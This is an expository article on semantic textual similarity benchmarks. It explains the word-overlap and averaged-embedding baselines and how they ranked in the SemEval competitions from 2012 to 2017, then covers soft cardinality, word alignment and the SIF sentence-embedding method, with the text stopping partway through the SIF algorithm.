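# Word-Overlap and Averaged-Embedding Baselines on Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmarks

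## The task, its scoring and the two baselines

Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the task of rating how equivalent two sentences are in meaning. A system gives each pair of sentences a number, and it is scored on how closely its numbers rise and fall with human ratings of the same pairs, which run from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). The task has direct uses in natural language processing, such as grading a machine translation against a human one or searching a collection by meaning. It is also a general test of methods that turn sentences into lists of numbers, since sentences with the same meaning should get similar lists.

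Two simple methods have served as baselines on this task. One counts the words the two sentences share. The other looks up a ready-made list of numbers for each word, averages the lists for each sentence and compares the two averages. Neither uses word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score against any other sentence. Even so, for years both methods matched or beat more elaborate neural networks.

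Most of the data come from a competition held every year from 2012 to 2017. Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) ran the first round, *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, as a pilot. It was a shared task, in which organisers publish a problem with test data and research teams submit systems for scoring. The organisers started it because they knew of no comparable collection of rated sentence pairs. One earlier set had only 65 pairs, and another consisted of whole documents. The first round had 35 teams and the last had 31. The organisers kept adding new kinds of text, including news headlines, video descriptions, forum posts and dictionary definitions.

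### The scale

The organisers wrote a definition for each of the six levels, so that people with no training in linguistics could apply them:

- 5: the sentences are completely equivalent.
- 4: they are mostly equivalent, and only unimportant details differ.
- 3: they are roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing.
- 2: they are not equivalent, but they share some details.
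- 1: they are not equivalent, but they are on the same topic.
- 0: they are completely dissimilar.

Each level comes with an official example. "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" illustrate a 5. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" illustrate a 2, because the flock leaves the nest in one sentence and enters it in the other. The boundary between 4 and 3 depends on which details a reader thinks are important. In the example for 4, both sentences describe two boys playing video games, but only one mentions a couch. In the example for 3, John is not a suspect in either sentence, but only one adds that he is a witness.

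These levels are based on human judgment rather than a formal theory of meaning. *SemEval-2016 Task 1* (Agirre, Banea and colleagues, 2016) defines two snippets as equivalent if a reasonable human judge would take them to mean the same thing. Judges read each pair without surrounding text and use their ordinary knowledge of the world to interpret it.

The organisers usually collected five ratings per pair from paid crowdworkers. Systems have to predict each pair's *gold score*, which is the average of those ratings or, for the 2016 English data, their median. In 2016 the organisers first discarded the ratings of workers whose scores correlated below 0.80 with those of the other workers.

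### Entailment, paraphrase and relatedness

STS is closely related to *textual entailment* and *paraphrase detection*. Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether a reader can infer one sentence from another. It runs in one direction, since a car is a vehicle but a vehicle is not necessarily a car. STS is symmetric, so swapping the two sentences should leave the score unchanged. Paraphrase detection is also symmetric, but it requires a yes-or-no answer, whereas STS measures degrees of similarity. In an example the organisers used in 2012 and 2013, a vehicle and a car are more similar than a wave and a car, although neither pair is equivalent in meaning.

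*Relatedness* is harder to distinguish from similarity, because it is also symmetric and graded. It covers any connection between two texts. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, give the example of "night" and "day", which are highly related but not particularly similar. *SemRel2024* (2024), a collection of relatedness ratings for 13 languages, gives the sentence-level example of "I caught a cold" and "I hope you feel better soon", which are clearly related but would get a low similarity score because they state different things. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, treat similarity as a subset of relatedness.

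The same distinction applies to single words, and it matters for the second baseline. *SimLex-999* (2014), a set of word pairs with similarity ratings, separates association (coffee and cup) from similarity (cup and mug). It was a response to WordSim-353, an older and popular test that gave coffee and cup a higher "similarity" rating than car and train. Word vectors are derived from which words appear near each other in text, and "coffee" often appears near "cup". A method that measures association can therefore appear to measure similarity if the test contains few pairs that are associated but dissimilar.

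In practice, researchers have not kept similarity and relatedness separate. *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli et al., 2014) presents sentence pairs, each with a relatedness rating on a 5-point scale and an entailment label (entailment, contradiction or neutral). Current evaluations use the relatedness ratings as an STS task. *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy, 2026), a survey, defines STS as assessing "the degree of semantic relatedness".

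### Scoring by correlation

A system does not have to use the 0 to 5 scale. It may return numbers in any range, because the organisers grade it by correlation with the gold scores rather than by its distance from them. If $x_i$ is the system's score for pair $i$, $y_i$ the gold score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ the two means, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

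The Pearson correlation $r$ equals 1 when the system's scores lie exactly on a rising straight line against the gold scores, and it is near 0 when there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation uses the same formula after replacing each score with its rank. For example, if three pairs have gold scores 0, 2 and 5 and a system returns 0.90, 0.91 and 0.99, Spearman is 1 because the order is correct, but Pearson is 0.95 because the differences between the system's scores are not proportional to those between the gold scores.

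The yearly competitions scored systems by Pearson correlation. Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2013) defended this choice in *SEM 2013 shared task*, arguing that Spearman reflects only differences in rank, while Pearson also reflects differences in value. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) later made Spearman the main STS measure in *MTEB*, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which now sets the convention for comparing embedding models. Papers usually multiply either correlation by 100, so a score of 72 typically means a Pearson correlation of 0.72 in a 2017 paper and a Spearman correlation of 0.72 in a 2025 paper. The two scores are not strictly comparable.

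Human judges do not agree perfectly with one another. In 2013 Agirre and colleagues correlated each annotator's ratings with the average of the others' and got between 65.8 (for pairs from machine-translation evaluation) and 87.2 (for dictionary definitions). They proposed these figures as an upper bound for systems, but a system can exceed them because averaging several ratings cancels some of the noise in each.

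### The word-overlap baseline

The organisers scored a *word-overlap baseline* alongside the submissions. It takes three steps:

1. Split each sentence into words (tokenise it).
2. Give each sentence a vector with one position for every word that occurs in either sentence. Write 1 where the sentence contains the word and 0 where it does not. A word that occurs twice still gets a single 1.
3. Take the cosine of the two vectors, that is, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

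With only ones and zeros, the dot product is the number of shared words, and the length of a vector is the square root of the number of distinct words in the sentence. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of words, the score is therefore

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

In lower case and without punctuation, the first sentence of the bird pair has six distinct words and the second has eight. They share "the", "is" and "in", so the score is 3/√(6 × 8) = 3/√48 = 0.43. The sentences in the nest pair have eight and six distinct words, but they share four ("they", "flew", "the", "nest") and score 4/√48 = 0.58. Word overlap therefore wrongly ranks the pair with the same meaning below the pair in which the birds fly opposite ways.

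Here is the same calculation for all six examples that Cer and colleagues print with the scale:

| Gold | First sentence | Shared words | Second sentence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The bird is bathing in the sink. | the, is, in | Birdie is washing itself in the water basin. | 0.43 |
| 4 | Two boys on a couch are playing video games. | two, boys, a, are, playing, video | Two boys are playing a video game. | 0.76 |
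| 3 | John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect. | john, said, he, is, a, not, suspect | "He is not a suspect anymore." John said. | 0.78 |
| 2 | They flew out of the nest in groups. | they, flew, the, nest | They flew into the nest together. | 0.58 |
| 1 | The woman is playing the violin. | the | The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar. | 0.17 |
| 0 | The black dog is running through the snow. | the, is, through | A race car driver is driving his car through the mud. | 0.36 |

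The baseline ranks the bird pair only fourth out of six, barely above the unrelated pair about a dog and a racing driver, because the sentences in each pair share only three words, all of them grammatical. Its correlation with the gold scores over the six pairs is still 0.52 by Pearson and 0.54 by Spearman, because the pairs with gold scores of 3 and 4 share more words than those with 0 and 1. A method can therefore rank the best match in the middle and still reach a respectable correlation, though six examples written to illustrate a scale are no evidence about a benchmark.

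Small choices in tokenisation change the scores. From 2012 to 2016 the organisers split sentences at white space, and in 2017 they used a tokeniser that also separates punctuation. If sentences are split only at white space and capitals are kept, "The" and "the" count as different words, and the bird pair's score drops from 0.43 to 0.40.

### The averaged-embedding baseline

The overlap baseline treats "bathing" and "washing" as no closer than "bathing" and "suspect". *Word embeddings* capture degrees of similarity between words. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, learned from large amounts of text so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. The two classic sets are word2vec, learned by training a model to predict the words around a given word, and GloVe, learned from counts of how often words occur near each other.

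The *averaged-embedding baseline*, or centroid method, starts from the same tokenised sentences. It looks up the vector $\mathbf{v}(w)$ of each word $w$ in a sentence $s$, adds the vectors up, and takes the cosine of the two sums:

$$\mathbf{v}(s) = \sum_{w \in s} \mathbf{v}(w), \qquad \text{sim}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{\mathbf{v}(s_1)\cdot\mathbf{v}(s_2)}{\|\mathbf{v}(s_1)\|\;\|\mathbf{v}(s_2)\|}$$

Some papers sum the word vectors and others average them. Both give the same cosine, because dividing a vector by the number of words changes only its length, and cosine depends only on direction. The organisers used this formula in 2016 and 2017 when picking sentence pairs for annotators to rate.

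A toy example with two-number vectors shows how averaging can repair an error like the one above. Let the first number stand loosely for birds and flight, the second for water and washing, and invent these values: bird (5, 1), birdie (4, 1), leaving (5, −1), bathing (2, 5), washing (1, 6), sink (2, 6), basin (1, 5). Now compare three stripped-down sentences:

- "bird bathing sink" has the average (3, 4).
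- "birdie washing basin" has the average (2, 4).
- "bird leaving sink" has the average (4, 2).

The first sentence is closer to the third by word overlap, with two words in common out of three (0.67), than to the second, with none (0). With averaged embeddings, it is closer to the second, its paraphrase. The cosine is 22/(5 × √20) = 0.98 for the first and second sentences and 20/(5 × √20) = 0.89 for the first and third.

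The repair works because the invented vectors for "bathing" and "washing" are close together, while the vector for "leaving" is far from both. Real vectors may not give the same result. Whether the nest pair would score below the bird pair depends on how far apart the vectors for "out" and "into" are, and these may be close because the two words appear in very similar contexts.

Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish sentences that contain the same words in a different order, whichever vectors are used. Cer and colleagues list "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" among the hard cases of 2017. Human judges gave the pair 1.8. Each sentence has seven distinct words and they share six, so the overlap score is 0.86, and the averaged vectors must also be close. Five of the best English entries that year, which were much more complicated systems, also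 scored the pair too high, between 3.2 and 5.0.

The score of an averaged-embedding baseline depends on the word vectors and on how the words are weighted. Cer and colleagues ran five sets of vectors on the test portion of the STS Benchmark and got Pearson correlations (times 100) from 40.6 with GloVe to 56.5 with word2vec. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, gave frequent words less weight and removed the direction common to all sentences, a method called smooth inverse frequency (SIF).

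### The STS Benchmark

By 2017 there were six years of competition data, and researchers were choosing their own subsets to test new methods on. Cer and colleagues therefore selected 8,628 English pairs from the 2012 to 2017 tasks, divided them into fixed training, development and test sets, and published the result as the *STS Benchmark*.

| Genre | Training | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
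| News | 3,299 | 500 | 500 | 4,299 |
| Captions | 2,000 | 625 | 625 | 3,250 |
| Forums | 450 | 375 | 254 | 1,079 |
| Total | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | 8,628 |

Half of the pairs are news sentences and headlines. More than a third are captions, which describe a picture or short video in one sentence, usually a brief and plain one. Forum posts make up the remaining eighth and come from a different competition year in each of the three parts. The selection leaves out several kinds of text from the yearly tasks, including dictionary definitions, machine-translation output and pairs of forum questions. Cer and colleagues advised researchers to tune systems on the development set and to use the test set sparingly, after fixing the design.

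Most later claims about progress on STS refer to this benchmark. In the last competition, the overlap baseline would have placed 23rd among the 44 systems that entered every main track. Five years later, Muennighoff and colleagues found that averaged GloVe vectors still beat BERT, a large neural network pretrained on text, when BERT had no further training for the purpose. The mean Spearman correlation over ten STS datasets was 61.9 for GloVe and 54.4 for BERT. Networks with such training already scored much higher, up to 82.6.

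The gap has since grown. On the STS Benchmark, GloVe averages reach a Spearman correlation of 61.5. *TextME* (2026) reports 91.9 for Qwen3-Embed-4B, an embedding model built on a large language model. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, measured 94.9 for the best of 26 embedding models and 92.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model prompted to rate each pair. They scored a fixed subset of the benchmark's pairs, so their figures are not exactly comparable with the older one, but sampling does not explain a gap of more than 30 points.

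The simple baselines are no longer competitive on the standard test. The remaining questions are why methods that don't use word order did so well on it for so long, and how much of their success came from the sentence pairs and the scoring.

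## How the baselines placed in the yearly competitions, 2012 to 2017

Every year the organisers scored the word-overlap baseline on the same test pairs as the submissions, so it can be ranked against them. Teams could submit up to three *runs*, each a complete set of scores for the test pairs, and the organisers ranked the runs. The table covers the English task for 2012 to 2016. For 2017 it gives the average over the main tracks, which included Arabic, Spanish and pairs that mixed two languages. Scores are Pearson correlations, averaged over each year's datasets and multiplied by 100.

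| Year | Runs | Best run | Median run | Word overlap | Place of word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 88 | 67.7 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 70th |
| 2013 | 89 | 61.8 | 48.3 | 36.4 | 73rd |
| 2014 | 38 | 76.1 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 27th |
| 2015 | 74 | 80.2 | 71.3 | 58.7 | 61st |
| 2016 | 119 | 77.8 | 69.3 | 51.3 | 100th |
| 2017 | 44 | 73.2 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 23rd |

*SemEval-2014 Task 10* (Agirre, Banea and colleagues, 2014) does not rank the baseline, but the baseline's score would place it 27th among the 35 runs submitted on time. The medians are also calculated from the organisers' results. The 2017 row counts only the 44 of 84 runs that entered every main track.

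Raw word overlap placed poorly from 2012 to 2016, beating between an eighth and a quarter of the runs and scoring 12 to 18 points below the median. Even these placings overstate how well it did, because some of the runs below it were incomplete or broken. In 2012 the run one place below it came from the winning team, which seems to have entered random numbers for two of the five datasets, judging by the run's name and near-zero scores. In 2014 the last-placed run covered only one of the six datasets. The 2012 organisers also published a score that pooled all the datasets into a single correlation, and the baseline came 87th on that score.

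In 2017, 22 runs ranked above the baseline and 22 below it. That year's ranking favoured systems that covered several languages. The organisers machine-translated the non-English sentence in mixed-language pairs before counting shared words, so the baseline worked in almost every track, while many submissions did well in some tracks and very badly in others. One run scored 75.6 on the English track and 13.7 on the Arabic one, and with an average of 52.0 it ranked one place below the baseline.

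Scores from different years are not comparable, because every year had new test sets. The baseline hardly changed, yet its score ranged from 36.4 to 58.7. In *DLS@CU*, Sultan, Bethard and Sumner (2015) also ran the winning system of 2015 on the earlier test sets, training it only on data available at the time. It scored 68.0 on the 2012 data, 65.4 on 2013, 77.9 on 2014 and 80.2 on 2015. A run is better judged by its rank and its distance from the other runs of the same year than by its score.

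### Refined lexical methods near the top

The rankings were higher for methods that still compare sentences word by word but count matches more cleverly. At least one of them finished in the top five every year except 2016.

| Year | Method | Score | Lead over word overlap | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Soft cardinality | 67.1 | 23.5 | 3rd |
| 2013 | Term alignment (team UMBC) | 61.8 | 25.4 | 1st |
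| 2014 | Word alignment (Sultan's team) | 76.1 | 25.4 | 1st |
| 2015 | Word alignment (Sultan's team) | 79.2 | 20.5 | 5th |
| 2015 | Word alignment with averaged embeddings (Sultan's team) | 80.2 | 21.4 | 1st |
| 2016 | "Overlap" run (team HHU) | 71.1 | 19.8 | 33rd |
| 2017 | Word information content with summed embeddings (team BIT) | 67.9 | 14.2 | 4th |

These methods beat the raw baseline by 14 to 25 points because they count matching words less crudely. They differ from it in how they decide when two different words match and how much each word counts, but none of them builds a representation of what a sentence asserts.

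### Soft cardinality

Jimenez, Gonzalez and Gelbukh (2010), in *Text comparison using soft cardinality*, argued that ordinary set operations are too rigid for comparing texts, because they ignore similarities between elements. Their alternative, *soft cardinality*, counts the elements of a set so that two similar elements add up to less than two. In its basic form the calculation has five steps:

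1. Give every pair of words a similarity between 0 and 1. A word has similarity 1 with itself.
2. For each word in the set, add up its similarities to all the words in the set, including itself. A word unlike any other gets 1, and a word with one near-twin gets almost 2.
3. Let each word contribute 1 divided by that sum, and add up the contributions. The result is the soft count $|A|'$.
4. Do this for each sentence and for the two sentences' words taken together. The soft number of shared words is $|A|' + |B|' - |A \cup B|'$.
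5. Put the soft counts into the overlap formula in place of the ordinary ones.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$|A|' = \sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{\sum_{b \in A} \text{sim}(a,b)}$$

If all different words have similarity 0, the soft count equals the ordinary count and the method reduces to the baseline.

For the 2012 competition, *Soft cardinality* (Jimenez, Becerra and Gelbukh, 2012) measured the similarity between words by splitting each word into short sequences of characters. In the bird pair from the rating scale, "bird" contains three two-letter sequences (bi, ir, rd), and "birdie" contains the same three plus two more (di, ie). The formula the baseline uses for sentences gives these two words a similarity of 3/√15 = 0.77. Each then counts as 1/1.77 = 0.56 of a word, so together they count as 1.13 words instead of 2.

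The two bird sentences have six and eight distinct words, and eleven when combined. If all other pairs of different words count as unrelated, the soft count of the combined words is 10.13 instead of 11, and the soft number of shared words is 6 + 8 − 10.13 = 3.87 instead of 3. The score rises from 0.43 to 3.87/√48 = 0.56, close to the nest pair's 0.58.

However, spelling is a poor guide to meaning. "Bathing" and "washing" share three of their six two-letter sequences and get a similarity of 0.50, but "bathing" and "nothing" share four and get 0.67. The method works because sentences that people rate as similar often contain related forms of the same word, such as "game" and "games", which are usually spelled alike.

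Soft cardinality came third in 2012, 0.65 points behind the winner. The system removed very common words, stemmed the rest and otherwise used only the text of the sentences. The winning system used more than a dozen kinds of resources and tools, including machine learning. Agirre and colleagues singled out soft cardinality as a notable exception among the leaders.

The method did less well in its second year. *SOFTCARDINALITY-CORE* (Jimenez, Becerra and Gelbukh, 2013) added two similarity measures based on which words occur in similar contexts, then combined everything with other features in a regression trained on the earlier data. The team's three runs came 18th, 22nd and 23rd. After the organisers released the human ratings, the team found that the similarity measures on their own would have come 6th, 7th and 8th, and that a plain average of them would have come 4th. The team could not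 have known before the deadline which variant to submit, but the comparison suggests that the regression made the results worse.

### Word alignment

Word alignment also looks for matches between different words, but it pairs up individual words and draws on a list of paraphrases instead of spelling. The system that Sultan and colleagues entered in 2014, and again with a small change in 2015, has four steps:

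1. Separate the *content words* of both sentences (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) from *stop words* (such as "the", "of" and "into").
2. Find pairs of content words that could correspond. Two words qualify if they are the same, if one is a one-letter misspelling of the other, or if the Paraphrase Database, a large collection of paraphrases, lists them as equivalent.
3. Score each candidate pair by a weighted sum of how similar the two words are and how similar their surroundings are, meaning their grammatical relations and neighbouring words. Then align pairs from the highest score downwards, so that a strong match claims its words before a weaker one can.
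4. Divide the number of aligned content words in both sentences by the total number of content words.

If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of content words in the two sentences, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the numbers of those that the aligner matched, the score is

$$\text{sim}(S_1, S_2) = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The 2014 version computed a separate proportion for each sentence and took their harmonic mean. The single proportion is simpler and did better on the earlier data.

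In the bird pair, the content words are "bird", "bathing" and "sink" in one sentence and "birdie", "washing", "water" and "basin" in the other. If the aligner links "bird" with "birdie", "bathing" with "washing" and "sink" with "basin", it matches six of the seven words, for a score of 0.86. In the nest pair, it links "flew" with "flew" and "nest" with "nest" but leaves "groups" and "together" unmatched, for a score of 4/6 = 0.67. The bird pair now correctly scores higher than the nest pair.

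The nest pair still scores too high, because "out" and "into" are stop words and the method ignores them. Sultan and colleagues named this as a weakness, since such words often carry negation and similar distinctions. The error is larger for the pair about the man, the dog and the canoe. Its two sentences have the same content words, so the aligner matches them all and returns the maximum score, even though the meanings differ. The aligner uses grammar only to choose between rival matches, so a word with one possible match is aligned to it whatever its role in the sentence.

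In one of their 2015 runs, Sultan and colleagues added a stricter feature that aligned two content words only if their surroundings had a word in common. This lowered the average correlation from 80.2 to 79.2. On that year's data, requiring shared context hurt more by missing matches than it helped by avoiding errors.

Others reached the same idea independently. The UMBC run that won in 2013 aligned related terms across the two sentences. In 2014 a run of the same type, by the team Meerkat Mafia, finished about 0.0001 behind Sultan's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Meerkat Mafia run took its word similarities from a statistical analysis of three billion words of English. Neither of the two leading runs of 2014 was trained on rated sentence pairs. By 2015 all three leading teams were aligning words, as Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2015) noted in *SemEval-2015 Task 2*.

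The organisers of the 2015 competition did not enter an averaged-embedding baseline, but Sultan and colleagues built one from 400-dimensional word2vec vectors, using only the content words. On its own, it would have scored 74.9 and come 22nd among the 74 runs, 16 points above word overlap and about four below alignment. Their winning English run used a regression to weight just two numbers for each pair, the cosine from this baseline and the alignment score, which is a refined form of word overlap.

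### Word weights in 2016 and 2017

After 2015, purely lexical runs no longer won, but they stayed well above the median. In 2016, HHU's unsupervised "Overlap" run came 33rd with a score of 71.1, and the team's "SameWordsNeuralNet" run came 66th. The organisers' word-overlap baseline scored nearly 20 points lower than "Overlap", despite the similar name. Much of that gap comes from pairs of forum questions, on which the baseline scored 3.8 and "Overlap" scored 60.9.

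In 2017 the team BIT took second place with a method built on *information content*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. A frequent word such as "the" has little of it, while a rare one such as "canoe" has a lot. BIT estimated word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a large sample of English, and combined them with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of concepts. The hierarchy allows a method to give two different words partial credit for a broader concept they share.

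One of BIT's three runs used only information content and, according to Cer and colleagues, outperformed every entry except the winning team's. Adding summed word embeddings, with more weight on rare words, produced BIT's best score of 67.9. On the Arabic track, LIM-LIG used only weighted sums of word embeddings and came second, 0.8 points behind the leader.

### Lexical matching inside the winning ensembles

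The winners of 2016 and 2017 were *ensembles*, systems that combine the scores of several models. Both used neural networks and kept lexical matching as a component.

The 2016 winner, the Samsung Poland NLP Team, built a recursive autoencoder, a neural network that merges word vectors step by step until one vector represents the sentence. The team added rewards and penalties from WordNet and combined the network with other similarity models, including a version of Sultan's. This ensemble scored 77.8. The team's run labelled "AE", apparently the autoencoder without the ensemble, scored 73.6 and came ninth. Sultan's team came tenth, also with 73.6. If "AE" does refer to the autoencoder alone, the network was no better than a system from Sultan's alignment team, and the gain came from combining different kinds of evidence.

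UWB placed second that year, combining counts of shared character sequences with neural networks that follow a sentence's grammatical structure. UMD-TTIC-UW was the exception near the top, using a single neural network with no hand-built features. It came sixth with 74.2, and Agirre and colleagues remarked on how well it did without such features.

The 2017 winner, ECNU, offers a cleaner comparison because its three runs separate the system's components. The team trained three regression models on hand-built features, including shared word sequences, edit distance, the longest common substring, Sultan's word alignments, machine-translation evaluation scores, and averaged word embeddings. It also trained four neural models that differed in how they turned a sentence into a vector. Three ignored word order, averaging word vectors either directly or after further processing. The fourth, a recurrent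 network called an LSTM, processed the words in sequence.

The full ensemble scored 73.2. The two runs that used a single feature-based model and no neural network scored 70.4 and 69.4, placing second and third among the runs. Adding neural models therefore raised the score by about three points, but the system would have won without them.

By 2017 alignment was common, and four of the top five teams used it in at least one run. One of them, fifth-placed FCICU, also averaged in soft cardinality. The exception was third-placed HCTI, which relied on a neural network without alignment and scored 66.0.

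### Reading the rankings

The competition results deserve some trust because teams could not tune their methods to the test ratings, as researchers can when comparing systems on published data. In the early rounds, teams downloaded the test pairs without the ratings and had 120 hours to return their scores. Soft cardinality came third under these conditions, matching far more complex systems.

A difference of one place means much less. In 2013 no run differed significantly from the one ranked next to it, and the second-best run was significantly better only than those ranked 7th or lower. In 2014 the first four runs were statistically tied. In 2015 Agirre and colleagues found no significant difference among the top ten runs, but Sultan and colleagues reported that their winning run's 0.7-point lead over the runner-up was highly significant.

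The organisers' significance test treats the two correlations as if they came from separate samples of pairs, although both systems scored the same pairs, so the test is conservative. The team's test estimates spread from the differences between the five datasets, which does not show how far either score would move on a new sample of sentences. The organisers' conclusion is safer. In 2017 the organisers switched to a test designed for two systems scored on the same data.

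Tuning can also move a run several places. Sultan's team submitted two runs in 2014 that scored the same on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, dictionary definitions, one scored 72.3 and placed 7th overall, while the other scored 85.9 and placed 1st. The team later wrote that choosing the right stop words had been key that year.

In 2012 most test pairs came from the same sources as the training pairs, and systems trained on rated pairs did best. In 2013 and 2014 the organisers supplied no training data matched to the new test sets, and the winning systems were unsupervised. Lexical methods may therefore have done well in those two years partly because trained systems transferred badly to new kinds of text.

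TakeLab, a publicly available system that combined many surface and word-meaning features, came second in 2012. In each of the next three years, the organisers retrained it on all the earlier data and ran it as an off-the-shelf comparison. It would have come 58th in 2013, 18th in 2014 and 42nd in 2015, though it beat word overlap by 7, 17 and 11 points in those years.

TakeLab's result in 2013 depended heavily on its training data. Agirre and colleagues also trained it separately for each test set, choosing whichever older data gave the best result on that set. Its score rose from 43.4 to 52.2, and its place from 58th to 27th. They called the higher score an upper bound because they had used the test ratings to choose the data. They also reran the 2012 winner, which had beaten TakeLab by 0.2 points that year. Trained on all the 2012 data, it would have come 6th in 2013, 52 places ahead of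 TakeLab with the same training data.

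## Why an average of word vectors can capture sentence meaning

The refined lexical methods that did well in the competitions gave partial credit for near-matches between words and more weight to informative words. An averaged-embedding baseline also gives partial credit, although its formula doesn't seem to compare individual words. It does compare them, because the dot product of two averaged vectors equals the average dot product over all pairs of words, one from each sentence.

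### Averaging as soft word overlap

The numerator of the cosine is the dot product of the two summed sentence vectors. A dot product distributes over addition, so for sentences $A$ and $B$

$$\Big(\sum_{w \in A} \mathbf{v}(w)\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{u \in B} \mathbf{v}(u)\Big) = \sum_{w \in A}\sum_{u \in B} \mathbf{v}(w)\cdot\mathbf{v}(u)$$

The method compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other and adds up the results. Each comparison is the cosine between the two word vectors multiplied by the lengths of both, so words with long vectors count for more.

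The toy vectors from the bird example show this in numbers. These are the nine dot products between "bird bathing sink" and "birdie washing basin":

| | birdie | washing | basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| bathing | 13 | 32 | 27 |
| sink | 14 | 38 | 32 |

The entries add up to 198, which is also the dot product of the summed vectors, (9, 12) and (6, 12). Dividing by the vectors' lengths, 15 and √180, gives the cosine of 0.98 found earlier. The largest entry is for "sink" and "washing", which are related but could not replace each other in a sentence. A word aligner would link "washing" to only one word, whereas the average includes its similarity to "bathing", "sink" and, slightly, "bird".

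Word overlap is a special case of this formula. Suppose that all word vectors have the same length $L$ and are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two different words is 0. Each shared word then contributes $L^2$ and every other pair contributes nothing. If no word occurs twice in a sentence, the sentence vectors have lengths $L\sqrt{|A|}$ and $L\sqrt{|B|}$, and the cosine becomes

$$\frac{L^2\,|A \cap B|}{L\sqrt{|A|}\;L\sqrt{|B|}} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

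This is the formula of the word-overlap baseline, so the averaged-embedding baseline is a soft version of it in which different words can partly match. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Don't Settle for Average, Go for the Max* about the "soft cosine", a 2014 measure that adds word similarities to a bag-of-words comparison. If the word similarities are cosines between embeddings, the soft cosine is equivalent to the averaged-embedding baseline.

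Random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so averaging them should give roughly the same scores as counting words. Aldarmaki and Diab (2018), in *Evaluation of Unsupervised Compositional Representations*, tested this by giving each word a random vector. On the STS Benchmark, the random vectors reached a Pearson correlation of 55.8, compared with 53.6 for vectors that only record which words occur. On SICK, the random vectors scored 60.2 and the word-occurrence vectors 61.1.

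### A model in which a topic produces words

The identity shows what an average computes, but not why a sum over all word pairs should reflect meaning or how much each word should count. Arora and Liang derived answers to both questions from a probabilistic model of text, and the result is the SIF method.

The model extends one that Arora published with other colleagues in 2016. It treats text as the output of a random process. At each moment a *discourse vector* $c$ of length 1 represents what the text is about. It drifts a little from word to word, and the process draws each word $w$ with probability

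$$\Pr[w \mid c] = \frac{\exp(c \cdot \mathbf{v}(w))}{Z_c}, \qquad Z_c = \sum_{w'} \exp(c \cdot \mathbf{v}(w'))$$

Words whose vectors point in the direction of the topic are therefore more likely. $Z_c$ is a sum over the whole vocabulary that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Because the topic moves slowly, a single vector $c_s$ can represent the topic of a whole sentence. The log-probability of a sentence with $n$ words is $c_s \cdot \sum_w \mathbf{v}(w) - n \log Z$. The model assumes that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which makes $Z$ about the same for every topic. Only the first term therefore depends on $c_s$, and it is largest when $c_s$ points in the same direction as the sum of the word vectors. The plain average is thus the maximum-likelihood estimate of the topic.

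This version of the model has no good explanation for words such as "the", which occur in sentences on any topic. Arora and Liang therefore added two smoothing terms:

- With probability $\alpha$, the process ignores the topic and draws a word according to its overall frequency $p(w)$.
- A *common discourse vector* $c_0$, at right angles to $c_s$, is mixed into the topic of every sentence. It makes words that lie in its direction, mostly grammatical ones, likely everywhere.

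The full model is

$$\Pr[w \mid c_s] = \alpha\,p(w) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\exp(\tilde{c}_s \cdot \mathbf{v}(w))}{Z}, \qquad \tilde{c}_s = \beta c_0 + (1-\beta)c_s$$

where $\beta$ sets the share of the common vector in the mixture. The estimate of the topic now takes three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of each word's probability and approximate it by a straight line around $\tilde{c}_s = 0$. The slope for word $w$ is $\frac{a}{a + p(w)}\,\mathbf{v}(w)$, where $a = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha Z}$.
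2. Add up the approximations for all the words in the sentence. Among vectors of length 1, the sum is largest for the one that points along $\sum_w \frac{a}{a+p(w)}\mathbf{v}(w)$, so the estimate is a weighted average.
3. Remove $c_0$, which is still part of this estimate. Its direction has to be estimated from many sentences, because it is what they have in common.

Frequent words get a small weight because they are weak evidence about the topic. "The" appears in most sentences regardless of topic, while "canoe" rarely appears unless the text is about canoes.

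### The algorithm and its weights

In practice SIF needs word vectors, a table of word frequencies, the sentences to compare and a value for $a$:

1. For each sentence, multiply every word vector by $a/(a+p(w))$ and average the results.
2. Put all the sentence vectors into one matrix and compute its first singular vector $u$, the direction that accounts for most of their total size. (Arora and Liang call it the first principal component, though they do not subtract the mean first.)
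3. From each sentence vector, subtract its projection on $u$: $\mathbf{v}(s) \leftarrow \mathbf{v}(s) - u\,u^{\top}\mathbf{v}(s)$.
4. Compare two sentences by the cosine of the resulting vectors.

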